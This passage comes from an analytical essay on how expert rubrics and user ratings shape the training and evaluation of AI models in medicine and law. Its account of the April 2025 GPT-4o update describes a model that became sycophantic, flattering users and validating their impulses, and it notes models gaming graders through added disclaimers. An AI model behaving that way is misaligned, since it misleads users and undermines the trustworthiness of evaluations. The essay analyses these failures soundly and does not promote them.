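| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The low figure for healthcare partly reflects how Mercor chose the tests. It wanted ones in which a model carries out a task instead of answering questions or giving advice, a rule that would exclude HealthBench. It also left out tests that leading models have mastered and capped the number per job family. The company calls the results provisional and expects a longer list to show more coverage. Mercor sells rubrics, so it benefits from pointing out where they are missing. The map is based on tests of finished models, so it can't show what the training data contains.

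The pattern is probably more reliable than the totals. Tests are more likely to cover a task if total pay in that occupation is higher. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs about equally. If a tenant asks how to respond to an eviction claim, a lawyer's criteria would probably include the possible defenses and the deadline. A court clerk might add that the court returns forms without a case number, or that people on low incomes can ask it to waive the fee. If nobody pays clerks to write criteria, a model gets no credit for this advice unless a lawyer happens to think of it. The choice of field therefore reflects the priorities of whoever pays for the work, and they have paid mainly for occupations with large payrolls.

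### Who counts as an expert

Akyürek and colleagues required the experts who worked on legal tasks for PRBench, Scale AI's legal and financial test, to have a law degree. Experts on the financial tasks needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. A new law graduate could therefore work on the legal tasks, but a housing adviser without a law degree could not, even after helping hundreds of tenants. The questions concern 114 countries and dependencies, but the experts wrote every user's message in English, so people who would ask in another language have little influence on what counts as a normal question in the test.

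Attending physicians at China's tertiary hospitals, the top tier of its hospital system, wrote about 1,800 of the 2,500 cases in the medical test by Zheng and colleagues. Nineteen chief and associate chief physicians checked the cases and could return each one for revision up to three times before the team dropped it, so the senior doctors had the final say. The researchers also based the test's scoring threshold on answers from physicians at top-ranked tertiary hospitals. A doctor in a township clinic, who may not be able to order a scan the same day, might write a different plan for the same chest pain. Under the guidance, case writers should consider whether an answer takes account of the care a patient can reach, but most of them work where the most care is available.

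### What the instructions ask for

Scale AI's rule that most readers should judge a criterion the same way also influences what the criteria are about. It favors "states the deadline for filing a response" over "gives sensible advice about whether to settle", even if the advice on settling matters more to the client. Another rule, that the rubric must cover every aspect of a perfect response, encourages long lists. Scale AI also had each criterion assigned to a category that Akyürek and colleagues developed with experts. The categories include risk and ethical disclosure for law, and auditability and regulatory disclosure for finance. A bank needs an answer that an auditor can follow. Someone deciding whether to pay off a loan early may not care about auditability, but a model trained on such a rubric would learn to provide it.

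The guidance in the Chinese test is more detailed. Before writing 30 criteria for a case, physicians could consult a list of 73 general questions that the researchers had compiled from earlier tests, interviews with experts and published work. Several come from law and public policy instead of medicine. They ask, for example, whether an answer

- avoids suggesting drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved
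- avoids words such as "miracle drug", which break advertising law
- gives a legal warning when it recommends a prescription drug
- sends patients to the right tier of hospital.

An oncologist might want to tell a patient about a drug available only abroad, but an answer that did so would fail the first of these questions, which follows the regulator's view over the physician's.

All 30 criteria for a case count equally, so a legal warning can earn as many points as the correct dose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weighting to future work. Across the 11 models they tested, answers met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication, disclaimers and compliance, but only 38.8% of those on the medical content of the case. The general criteria are evidently easier to meet, so training on such a rubric could raise scores quickly through added disclaimers. In Scale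 AI's 2026 experiment, training on machine-written rubrics similarly increased boilerplate safety advice.

### How often physicians disagree

Physicians often disagree even when applying the same criterion to the same answer. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians for OpenAI's health test. Each judgment records whether one answer to one request met one criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 combinations of request, answer and criterion. The data include 34 general criteria that apply to many requests, but not the thousands that physicians wrote for single requests.

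The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Overall, they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have by chance.

To find the source of the variation, the researchers modeled each mark $y$ (1 for met, 0 for not met) as

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

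Here $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is the physician's general leniency, $b$ is how easily answers meet the criterion, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else about the case. The individual physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and the case for the remaining 81.8%. A physician who is stricter than usual marks only about 7 percentage points fewer criteria as met than an average colleague. Removing the marks of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of split cases by 0.06 points, so a developer can't get rid of disagreement by dismissing a few harsh or lenient graders. OpenAI had listed differing tolerance for risk as a likely cause of disagreement. If it was one, its effect must vary from case to case, because physicians differ little in overall strictness.

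The 81.8% overstates the share of variance due to disagreement, since $\varepsilon$ also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. Pairs of physicians disagreed 22% of the time. When two marks differ, their squared difference is 1, so the average squared difference is 0.22. This is twice the variance within a case, which is therefore about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, about 60% of the variation comes from physicians marking the same case differently, and about 40% from differences between criteria and between answers.

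Physicians had separately tagged some of the requests by the kind of uncertainty they involved. For each kind, the odds ratio in the table compares the odds of a split with the odds for requests that involved no uncertainty.

| Request | Cases | Cases with a split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

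Physicians may easily agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled, but when a request lacks context, each may fill the gap differently. If a parent asks about a feverish baby without giving its age, one physician may picture a newborn and fail an answer that advises fluids and rest, while another pictures a toddler and passes it. Developers could reduce such disagreements by writing fuller requests, but real users often leave details out. The kind of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

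Some of the disagreement may come from the nature of the criteria. Three language models sorted them into factual, procedural and normative ones, which concern what an answer ought to be like. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The models agreed only moderately, and their individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%, so the classification is rough. Applying a criterion such as "conveys the right degree of urgency" (an invented example) means deciding how many needless trips to hospital are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, and medical knowledge alone can't settle that. Physicians split on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals. Criteria with more normative language produced more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of it.

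No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked at the same specimen again repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

One case in the Chinese test describes a person with diabetes, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave sound general advice but left some points implicit, such as exactly when to call for emergency help. Two groups of physicians marked the answer very differently because they disagreed on whether general advice should count toward a specific criterion. Scale AI's researchers treated it as an error when a judge model accepted an implied point as a stated one, but physicians disagree about when an implied point should count.

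### What happens to the minority view

A developer who wants a single mark for each criterion has to settle such splits. Suppose 60% of physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion. If three of them mark it and the majority decides, the probability that the verdict is "met" is

$$3(0.6)^2(0.4) + (0.6)^3 = 0.648$$

If 60% of physicians approve of an answer, the probability that a panel's majority approves it rises to about 98% with 101 physicians. A larger panel makes the verdict more stable, but the verdict no longer reflects the 40% who disagree. The model then earns the full reward for the answer, and a judge model that sides with the minority is marked wrong.

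Two raters can't produce a majority when they disagree. In the same example, both would mark the criterion as met 36% of the time, both would mark it as not met 16% of the time, and they would disagree 48% of the time. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two raters, so most of the disagreements were ties. A developer could drop the tied cases, but this would remove the most contested judgments and make physicians appear to agree more than they do. A rule that gives credit only when both raters mark the criterion as met would always follow the stricter physician's judgment. Whoever writes the rule for ties therefore settles many medical questions, even if they have no opinion on them.

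Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping all the marks, so that a test can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. A developer could do the same in training by giving the answer in the example a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. Training would still favor the majority's preferred answer, but less strongly.

Some projects deal with disagreement by removing graders. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, and 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects did the grading, three to each comparison. A separate team could exclude anyone who failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. But a rule based on agreement can't distinguish a careless grader from an expert with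 a well-founded minority view.

Disagreement can also go unrecorded. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes five clinical tasks with 184 criteria, each marked by a single expert. Colleagues reviewed the work, but no second expert independently marked every criterion, so readers can't tell from the published marks how many a different physician would have changed.

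### Published evidence or clinical experience

In *GAPS* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues at Peking University People's Hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group object to relying on individual physicians at all. They argue that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without explaining why one point matters more than another, and that nothing links the criteria to the medical evidence, so a reader can't tell whether guidelines support a "correct" answer.

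Their alternative derives the criteria from published evidence. A language model starts with a clinical guideline and the literature it cites. For each question, it specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter. It looks first for guidelines, then systematic reviews and randomized trials, then weaker studies. It writes an answer from what it finds and turns that into criteria with citations. Some criteria penalize bad advice, and a single dangerous recommendation reduces the score to zero. The first test, on lung cancer, has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. Five senior clinicians checked the automated marking and agreed with it 90% of the time.

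This method makes the source of each criterion visible, but it works best where the evidence is already good. The researchers discarded invented cases that had no support in the literature, and only 7 of the 92 questions concern "gray zones" with partial support. Their example is how to manage a small lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, which no guideline addresses directly. A patient in that position depends on a physician's experience. Guidelines also contain expert judgment, so the method partly replaces individual physicians' views with a committee's. Chen and colleagues accept that people still need to check the generated rubrics.

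Evidence-based medicine supports parts of both positions. *Med-R²* (2025) explains that the hierarchy of evidence puts expert opinion at the bottom because experts may have conflicts of interest and tend to choose evidence that confirms what they already believe. But it also defines evidence-based medicine as combining the best research with clinical expertise. The low rank means that an expert's opinion is weak proof that a treatment works in general, not that a physician should ignore what is unusual about a particular patient.

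Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google Research note in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) that clinicians often have good reasons to depart from guidelines. A patient may have several diseases at once or refuse a treatment, or the local hospital may lack the equipment. The researchers built their test from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians that uses expert opinion where research is scarce or contradictory.

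They also gave 200 of the test's cases to nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience after training. The physicians' plans were judged adherent to the reference in 50.5% of cases, but only 2.0% of the plans contained a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose. Many of the cases belonged to hospital or specialist care, where primary care physicians may lack the necessary knowledge, and adherence on specialist cases was 30.2%. The researchers add that physicians usually write short notes about what matters most. A rubric based on the reference work would penalize physicians for points they deliberately left out as well as those they forgot, while one based on their own plans would miss the tests they forgot.

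Rubrics can rely on physicians and still show their evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a record of its source, including the publisher, year, region and intended patients. The sources come from a collection of about 40,000 documents in three tiers, with guidelines and official safety documents at the top, professional consensus statements in the middle, and textbooks and hospital procedures at the bottom. The researchers defined these tiers themselves and say they are not a validated grading system. A reader who disagrees with a criterion can at least check whether it comes from a national guideline or a textbook. But knowing the source won't settle a dispute over how urgent or reassuring an answer should sound, because such criteria rest on a value judgment, not a medical claim.

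Replacing specialists with automated methods may also make the criteria worse. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites recent work that found a gap of about 27 percentage points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics applied by the same judge. The HealthBench training runs in *Rubrics as Rewards* showed no clear gap, so the size of the gap may depend on the subject and on what the researchers measure.

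### National standards

Physicians in different countries use different thresholds, drugs and routes to treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US and international editions of the same reference work and wrote 731 pairs of cases where their recommendations differ. Seven of Google's Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Web search raised their international scores by 4.2 points and left their US scores almost unchanged. Giving the models the right edition reduced the gap to 5.4 points. The models sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying American criteria for diagnosis or treatment.

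The international edition draws only on American, British, European and Australasian guidelines, so the comparison offers little evidence about care in Nigeria or India. One of the Gemini models also graded the answers. The researchers think the gap arises because the models already know American practice better, which probably has more to do with pretraining than with rubrics. But if American physicians write most of the rubrics, training on them would reinforce the same habits. The clinicians who wrote the five tasks with 184 criteria relied mainly on British and American guidance, and the researchers warn that the criteria may not transfer to other health systems.

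Zheng and colleagues built a standard for China. Under their list of general questions, physicians should prefer Chinese guidelines, then East Asian and pan-Asian ones, and explain any use of guidelines from further down the order. They warn that their test would need new validation elsewhere. The Beijing team behind *GAPS*, however, based its lung cancer test on a guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers. So the nationality of a rubric's writers doesn't determine which country's standards it contains, and a Chinese patient could get different advice from models trained on these two sets of criteria.

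### Tested knowledge or professional habit

One argument for professional standards is that they preserve knowledge that outsiders lack and that others have checked. Physicians know that fever in a very young baby is urgent, for example, while a crowdworker who has raised three healthy children might not. Professional training also exposes people to rare cases and to colleagues who correct them, and those with licenses can lose them.

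A less favorable view is that the same standards reflect a profession's habits, its fear of lawsuits and its interest in keeping clients. Advice to see a doctor or hire a lawyer may protect the person who asks, but it also protects professionals from blame and brings them work. The legal warnings in the Chinese list and the disclosure categories in PRBench fit this view, although warnings can also prevent harm. Other questions in the Chinese list discourage defensive habits, such as replacing useful information with a generic disclaimer, refusing legitimate questions, or causing alarm about minor symptoms.

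None of these works measures how far specialists' criteria favor their own profession. A developer could check whether specialists follow their own criteria. Physicians missed two thirds of the criteria when they answered the Chinese cases, and the missed criteria may include advice that they demand from a model but don't consider worth giving themselves. Testing this would require knowing which criteria they missed, but the published figures give only totals. A developer could also have a neighboring profession review the criteria. A pharmacist or nurse might notice when a rubric sends patients to a physician for something they could safely handle without one.

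People outside the professions can also set the standard. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers drew on community members to write criteria for pictures of objects such as guide canes, a traditional board game called Pallanguzhi and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala. A researcher who had not spoken with the participants then applied the criteria, and sometimes interpreted them differently than the rubric's designer had intended. Annotators also disagreed over whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative" or a boat suitably long and narrow. A judge model that marks answers against physicians' criteria has the same problem, because it is given only the wording, not the discussions in which the physicians settled what the words meant.

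## Where specialists and users judge answers differently

Specialists may write the criteria, but the patients and clients who read the answers also judge them, whether in experiments, by clicking a thumbs-up button, or by coming back the next day. Developers still use these signals because they are cheap and plentiful, but the signals often conflict with specialists' judgments of the same answers.

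### Readers and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay readers can tell good medical advice from bad. They took 150 patient questions that physicians had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a far weaker model than those in use now, write another answer to each. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers used those judgments to put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

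In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten answers without knowing who had written them and imagined being the patient. All ratings except validity use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Readers' judgment | Physicians' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
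| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated GPT-3's accurate answers slightly higher than its inaccurate ones on every question, so they did notice some difference. But they rated the inaccurate answers at least as highly as the physicians' answers. On trust, the accurate answers scored 0.20 points higher than the inaccurate ones, which scored 0.21 points higher than the physicians', although that second gap could be chance. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to prefer GPT-3's accurate answers to its inaccurate ones, but also to prefer its inaccurate answers to a physician's.

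One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A physician said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the operation might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader without medical training can't tell which answer is right, and GPT-3's caution sounds responsible. In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a physician or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

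The paper's title overstates this evidence. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" counted as low-accuracy, so the group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians who sorted the answers also apparently knew that a model had written them. When six other physicians rated GPT-3's and the HealthTap answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower. Different people did the two sets of ratings, so this doesn't prove bias, but some of GPT-3's "inaccurate" answers may have been as good as those by the HealthTap physicians.

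The HealthTap physicians also wrote quickly, and one answer about taping fingers is full of typing errors. Readers may have been rewarding clean prose.

### Legal advice that people would act on

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments with British law. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property, modeled on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered them. UK residents read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

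The 50 people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the gap was smaller (7.08 against 6.82) but still statistically reliable. Another 50 people, who saw the source labelled, rated the two almost equally (7.42 and 7.30). A last group of 110 tried to tell the texts apart. Given one of each, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

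One question came from a homeowner whose council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying to avoid fines. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the council can restrict its material or color only in special cases, such as a listed building or a conservation area. If the lawyer is right, a reader who trusted ChatGPT might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

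But Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so they can't say how often readers preferred the worse answer. They also can't say why readers leaned toward ChatGPT. Length, which strongly affected the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, doesn't explain it, because ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. ChatGPT used more difficult language, and the researchers suspect that readers mistook complexity for quality. In the medical experiment, however, people found the AI answers easier to understand. The lawyers who wrote the answers worked unpaid, and one was a co-author. They also wrote in an unfamiliar format, since a lawyer rarely advises a client in one paragraph, so the results may show that ChatGPT is better at short summaries rather than at legal help.

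People who express confidence in an answer during an experiment may not act on it, but there is some evidence that they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People therefore have some protection when bad advice comes with a bad argument, but training on human approval may weaken that protection because it rewards convincing arguments.

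### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had to choose between users' approval and its own testers' doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each ChatGPT update with several reward signals, such as ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. For an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

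OpenAI believes that the added signals weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. It has not published any weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If $w$ is the weight on the clicks, the two rewards are

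$$r_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \qquad r_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w$$

With $w$ at 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64. The two are equal at 0.4, and at 0.5 the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. A model can learn to flatter without anyone deciding that flattery is good. Several changes that each look harmless in testing can together shift the balance enough for the flattering answer to score higher. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened, with clicks as one of several causes.

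Before release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The users liked it, and automated tests of its behavior also looked good. But none of the automated tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who talk to each model before release said it "felt" slightly off. These experts were model designers familiar with OpenAI's written principles, not psychologists or physicians. OpenAI released the model anyway on April 24 and 25, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

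Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning than OpenAI did in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told them that users had preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some of the reporters' sources were anonymous, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so it's hard to know how specific the warning was. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

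Users were also the first to object in public, complaining about the unearned praise as soon as the model reached everyone. One got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a compliment may be annoyed a week later by a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant. We can't check whether that happened here, because the people in the A/B test and the people who complained were probably not the same, but the public reaction was closer to the testers' judgment than to the A/B results. The conflict was at least partly between users' quick reactions to single answers and their considered views of the product.

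OpenAI responded by promising to block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It kept using user feedback, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept that version as the default because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

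### Mental health and the less agreeable model

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025 and then worked with clinicians on how the new model should respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom contributed by writing ideal answers, analyzing and rating models' answers, and giving general guidance. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, used them in training the model, and had outside experts review them.

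Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. OpenAI separately ran automated tests of the August and October versions of GPT-5.

| Subject | Answers reviewed | Drop in undesired answers since GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
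| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the automated scores. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so part of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from learning what the automated grader accepts. But all the figures come from OpenAI. The company reports how much bad answers fell but not how many remained, and it does not say whether the clinicians who rated answers had also written ideal ones.

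Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If half of the answers were undesirable, two people marking at random would agree 50% of the time, which would put the clinicians roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Physicians marking HealthBench's general criteria agreed about as often as these clinicians did.

User ratings can't replace clinicians in judging conversations that involve psychosis or mania, because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of either condition, so an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If the new model harmed all seven and pleased everyone else slightly, the average rating would go up. People in a delusional state may also approve of an answer that confirms the delusion, so even a test of those seven alone might favor the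 more harmful model.

Other specialists also liked the new model. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 tailored its advice to a person's symptoms instead of just pointing to a crisis line, although it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. But many users found GPT-5 colder. On October 14, about two weeks before OpenAI published the clinicians' results, Altman wrote that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. He said OpenAI would relax most of the restrictions. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying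 memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

Users who objected to losing GPT-4o complained about much more than safety measures. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, first when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default and again in early 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o further. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 items from the movement by theme. Only 4,540, or 7.9%, were about changes that OpenAI had made through safety mechanisms, routing to other models or similar settings. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another analysis of the complaints, people who had built GPT-4o into their work described its successor as less creative and less reliable. One had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost access without notice.

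Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the complaints as judgments of quality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion chatbots supports treating the complaints as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. But users who missed a tool tuned for their work had a practical objection, and both reactions appeared under the same hashtag. None of this research measured how users reacted to the clinicians' October changes in particular.

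Safer answers don't have to be less popular. OpenAI reports that users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without a later safeguard, which was meant to recognize risk that only becomes clear over the course of conversations. A safeguard that acts only in rare dangerous conversations has little effect on other users.

### Satisfaction without benefit

Specialists give ratings and users click before anyone knows whether an answer helped. Microsoft researchers have studied whether an answer suits its reader's knowledge, which might affect how much it helps. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 English conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated the expertise of the user and the chatbot on a five-step scale from novice to expert, and an automated method estimated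 the user's satisfaction.

About 64% of the users appeared to be novices in the subject, while 77% of Copilot's responses were at the two highest levels of expertise. Users seemed satisfied with expert-level answers whatever their own level. Satisfaction fell when Copilot answered below the user's level, and turned negative once the user was one level ahead. This pattern held for complex tasks, where the correlation between the gap and satisfaction was -0.29, but hardly for simple ones, where it was -0.04.

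Novices and beginners nevertheless wrote more when Copilot answered at their own level. A developer who relied on the satisfaction estimates would have Copilot always write like an expert, while one who relied on how much people wrote would have it match the reader's level. Neither measure shows who learned more, because a novice may like an impressive answer but misunderstand it, and a long conversation can reflect interest or confusion. Palta and colleagues note that all their results are correlations. They also used a model to estimate satisfaction instead of asking the users.

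Long-term studies give more reason to doubt that people benefit from the chatbots they enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users temporarily lifted their mood but brought no lasting improvement on standard questionnaires about loneliness, depression, anxiety and general well-being. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. ChatGPT isn't necessarily the cause, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. Either way, a high rate of users coming back, one of the measures that favored the April update, is a poor sign that people are better off.

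Sometimes it isn't clear which outcome is good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran it with students and then with a national online sample. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. If the plans were bad, the conversation may have helped them. A career counselor grading the transcripts could judge whether the questions were good, but not whether a participant was right to doubt their plans.

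Trials with medical students have a clearer measure, the correct diagnosis, though the students know far more than a typical patient. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students worked through written cases with a language model and 34 without one. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did.

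In a small trial with simulated trauma emergencies, by contrast, access to a model improved neither speed nor accuracy. According to *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams stopped to read the model's output, talked to each other less and often left decisions to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that poorly written prompts and too much reliance on the model contributed. The two trials differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results. However, a rubric that scores an answer by itself can't detect either problem, because both depend on how people use the model.

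Patients have more at stake. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. The test used written cases, not real patients, and the results may partly reflect its design. A reexamination, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the format affects how often models appear to fail.

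### What specialists notice about the reader

Specialists who write criteria have to guess what readers need, and the medical experiment suggests where they might guess wrong. The physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source scored only accuracy, strength and completeness. Lay readers' ratings of GPT-3's accurate answers and the HealthTap answers differed most on how easy the answers were to understand. The physicians may well have noticed this too, but they weren't asked about it. A rubric built from their three questions would have given no credit for ease of understanding.

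The order of an answer can matter as much as its wording. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a response to a dizzy user that contains relevant medical information but leaves the most important next step, asking the user for a missing detail, until the end. A physician using criteria that only check whether the question is there would award the points, but someone who feels faint may stop reading before reaching it. A specialist could write a criterion that requires the next step to come first, but only if they think about a frightened reader while writing it.

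Lawyers may face the same difficulty. Schneiders and colleagues observe that lawyers tend to present both sides and avoid certainty, partly because a client can sue them for bad advice. Clients may need to hear that caution, but it may also leave them unsure what to do. None of these experiments tested the difficulty directly by asking lawyers or physicians to predict what their clients want from an answer and then asking the clients.

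## When a professional's judgment can stand in for the user's

A physician who writes a rubric for a patient's question judges answers on behalf of people they will never meet. Developers who rely on that judgment over users' own ratings can defend the choice with an argument for delegation:

1. Users often can't tell whether an answer was good, even after they have acted on it.
2. If they knew what the specialist knows, they would defer to the specialist.
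3. The specialist's judgment is therefore better evidence of their interest than their own rating.

The argument is much stronger for matters of fact than for choices between things that people value differently.

### Services that buyers can't judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never learn whether they got it. For example, a customer whose mechanic replaced the gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Medical and legal advice is often a credence good too. Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of a feverish newborn to wait until morning, and the baby recovers. The parent may click thumbs-up on dangerous advice. A physician who knows how often such fevers come from serious infections can judge the advice without waiting for the outcome.

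Users can judge some answers easily, such as a spreadsheet formula, because they soon see whether it works. Many professional answers have some parts that users can judge and others that they can't. A patient can't check a dose, but knows better than any physician whether they understood the instructions. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers found GPT-3's answers easier to follow than physicians' answers, but they also trusted its inaccurate ones. Users' ratings are therefore poor evidence about accuracy, but a developer who ignores them completely loses useful evidence about clarity.

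### What a better-informed user would want

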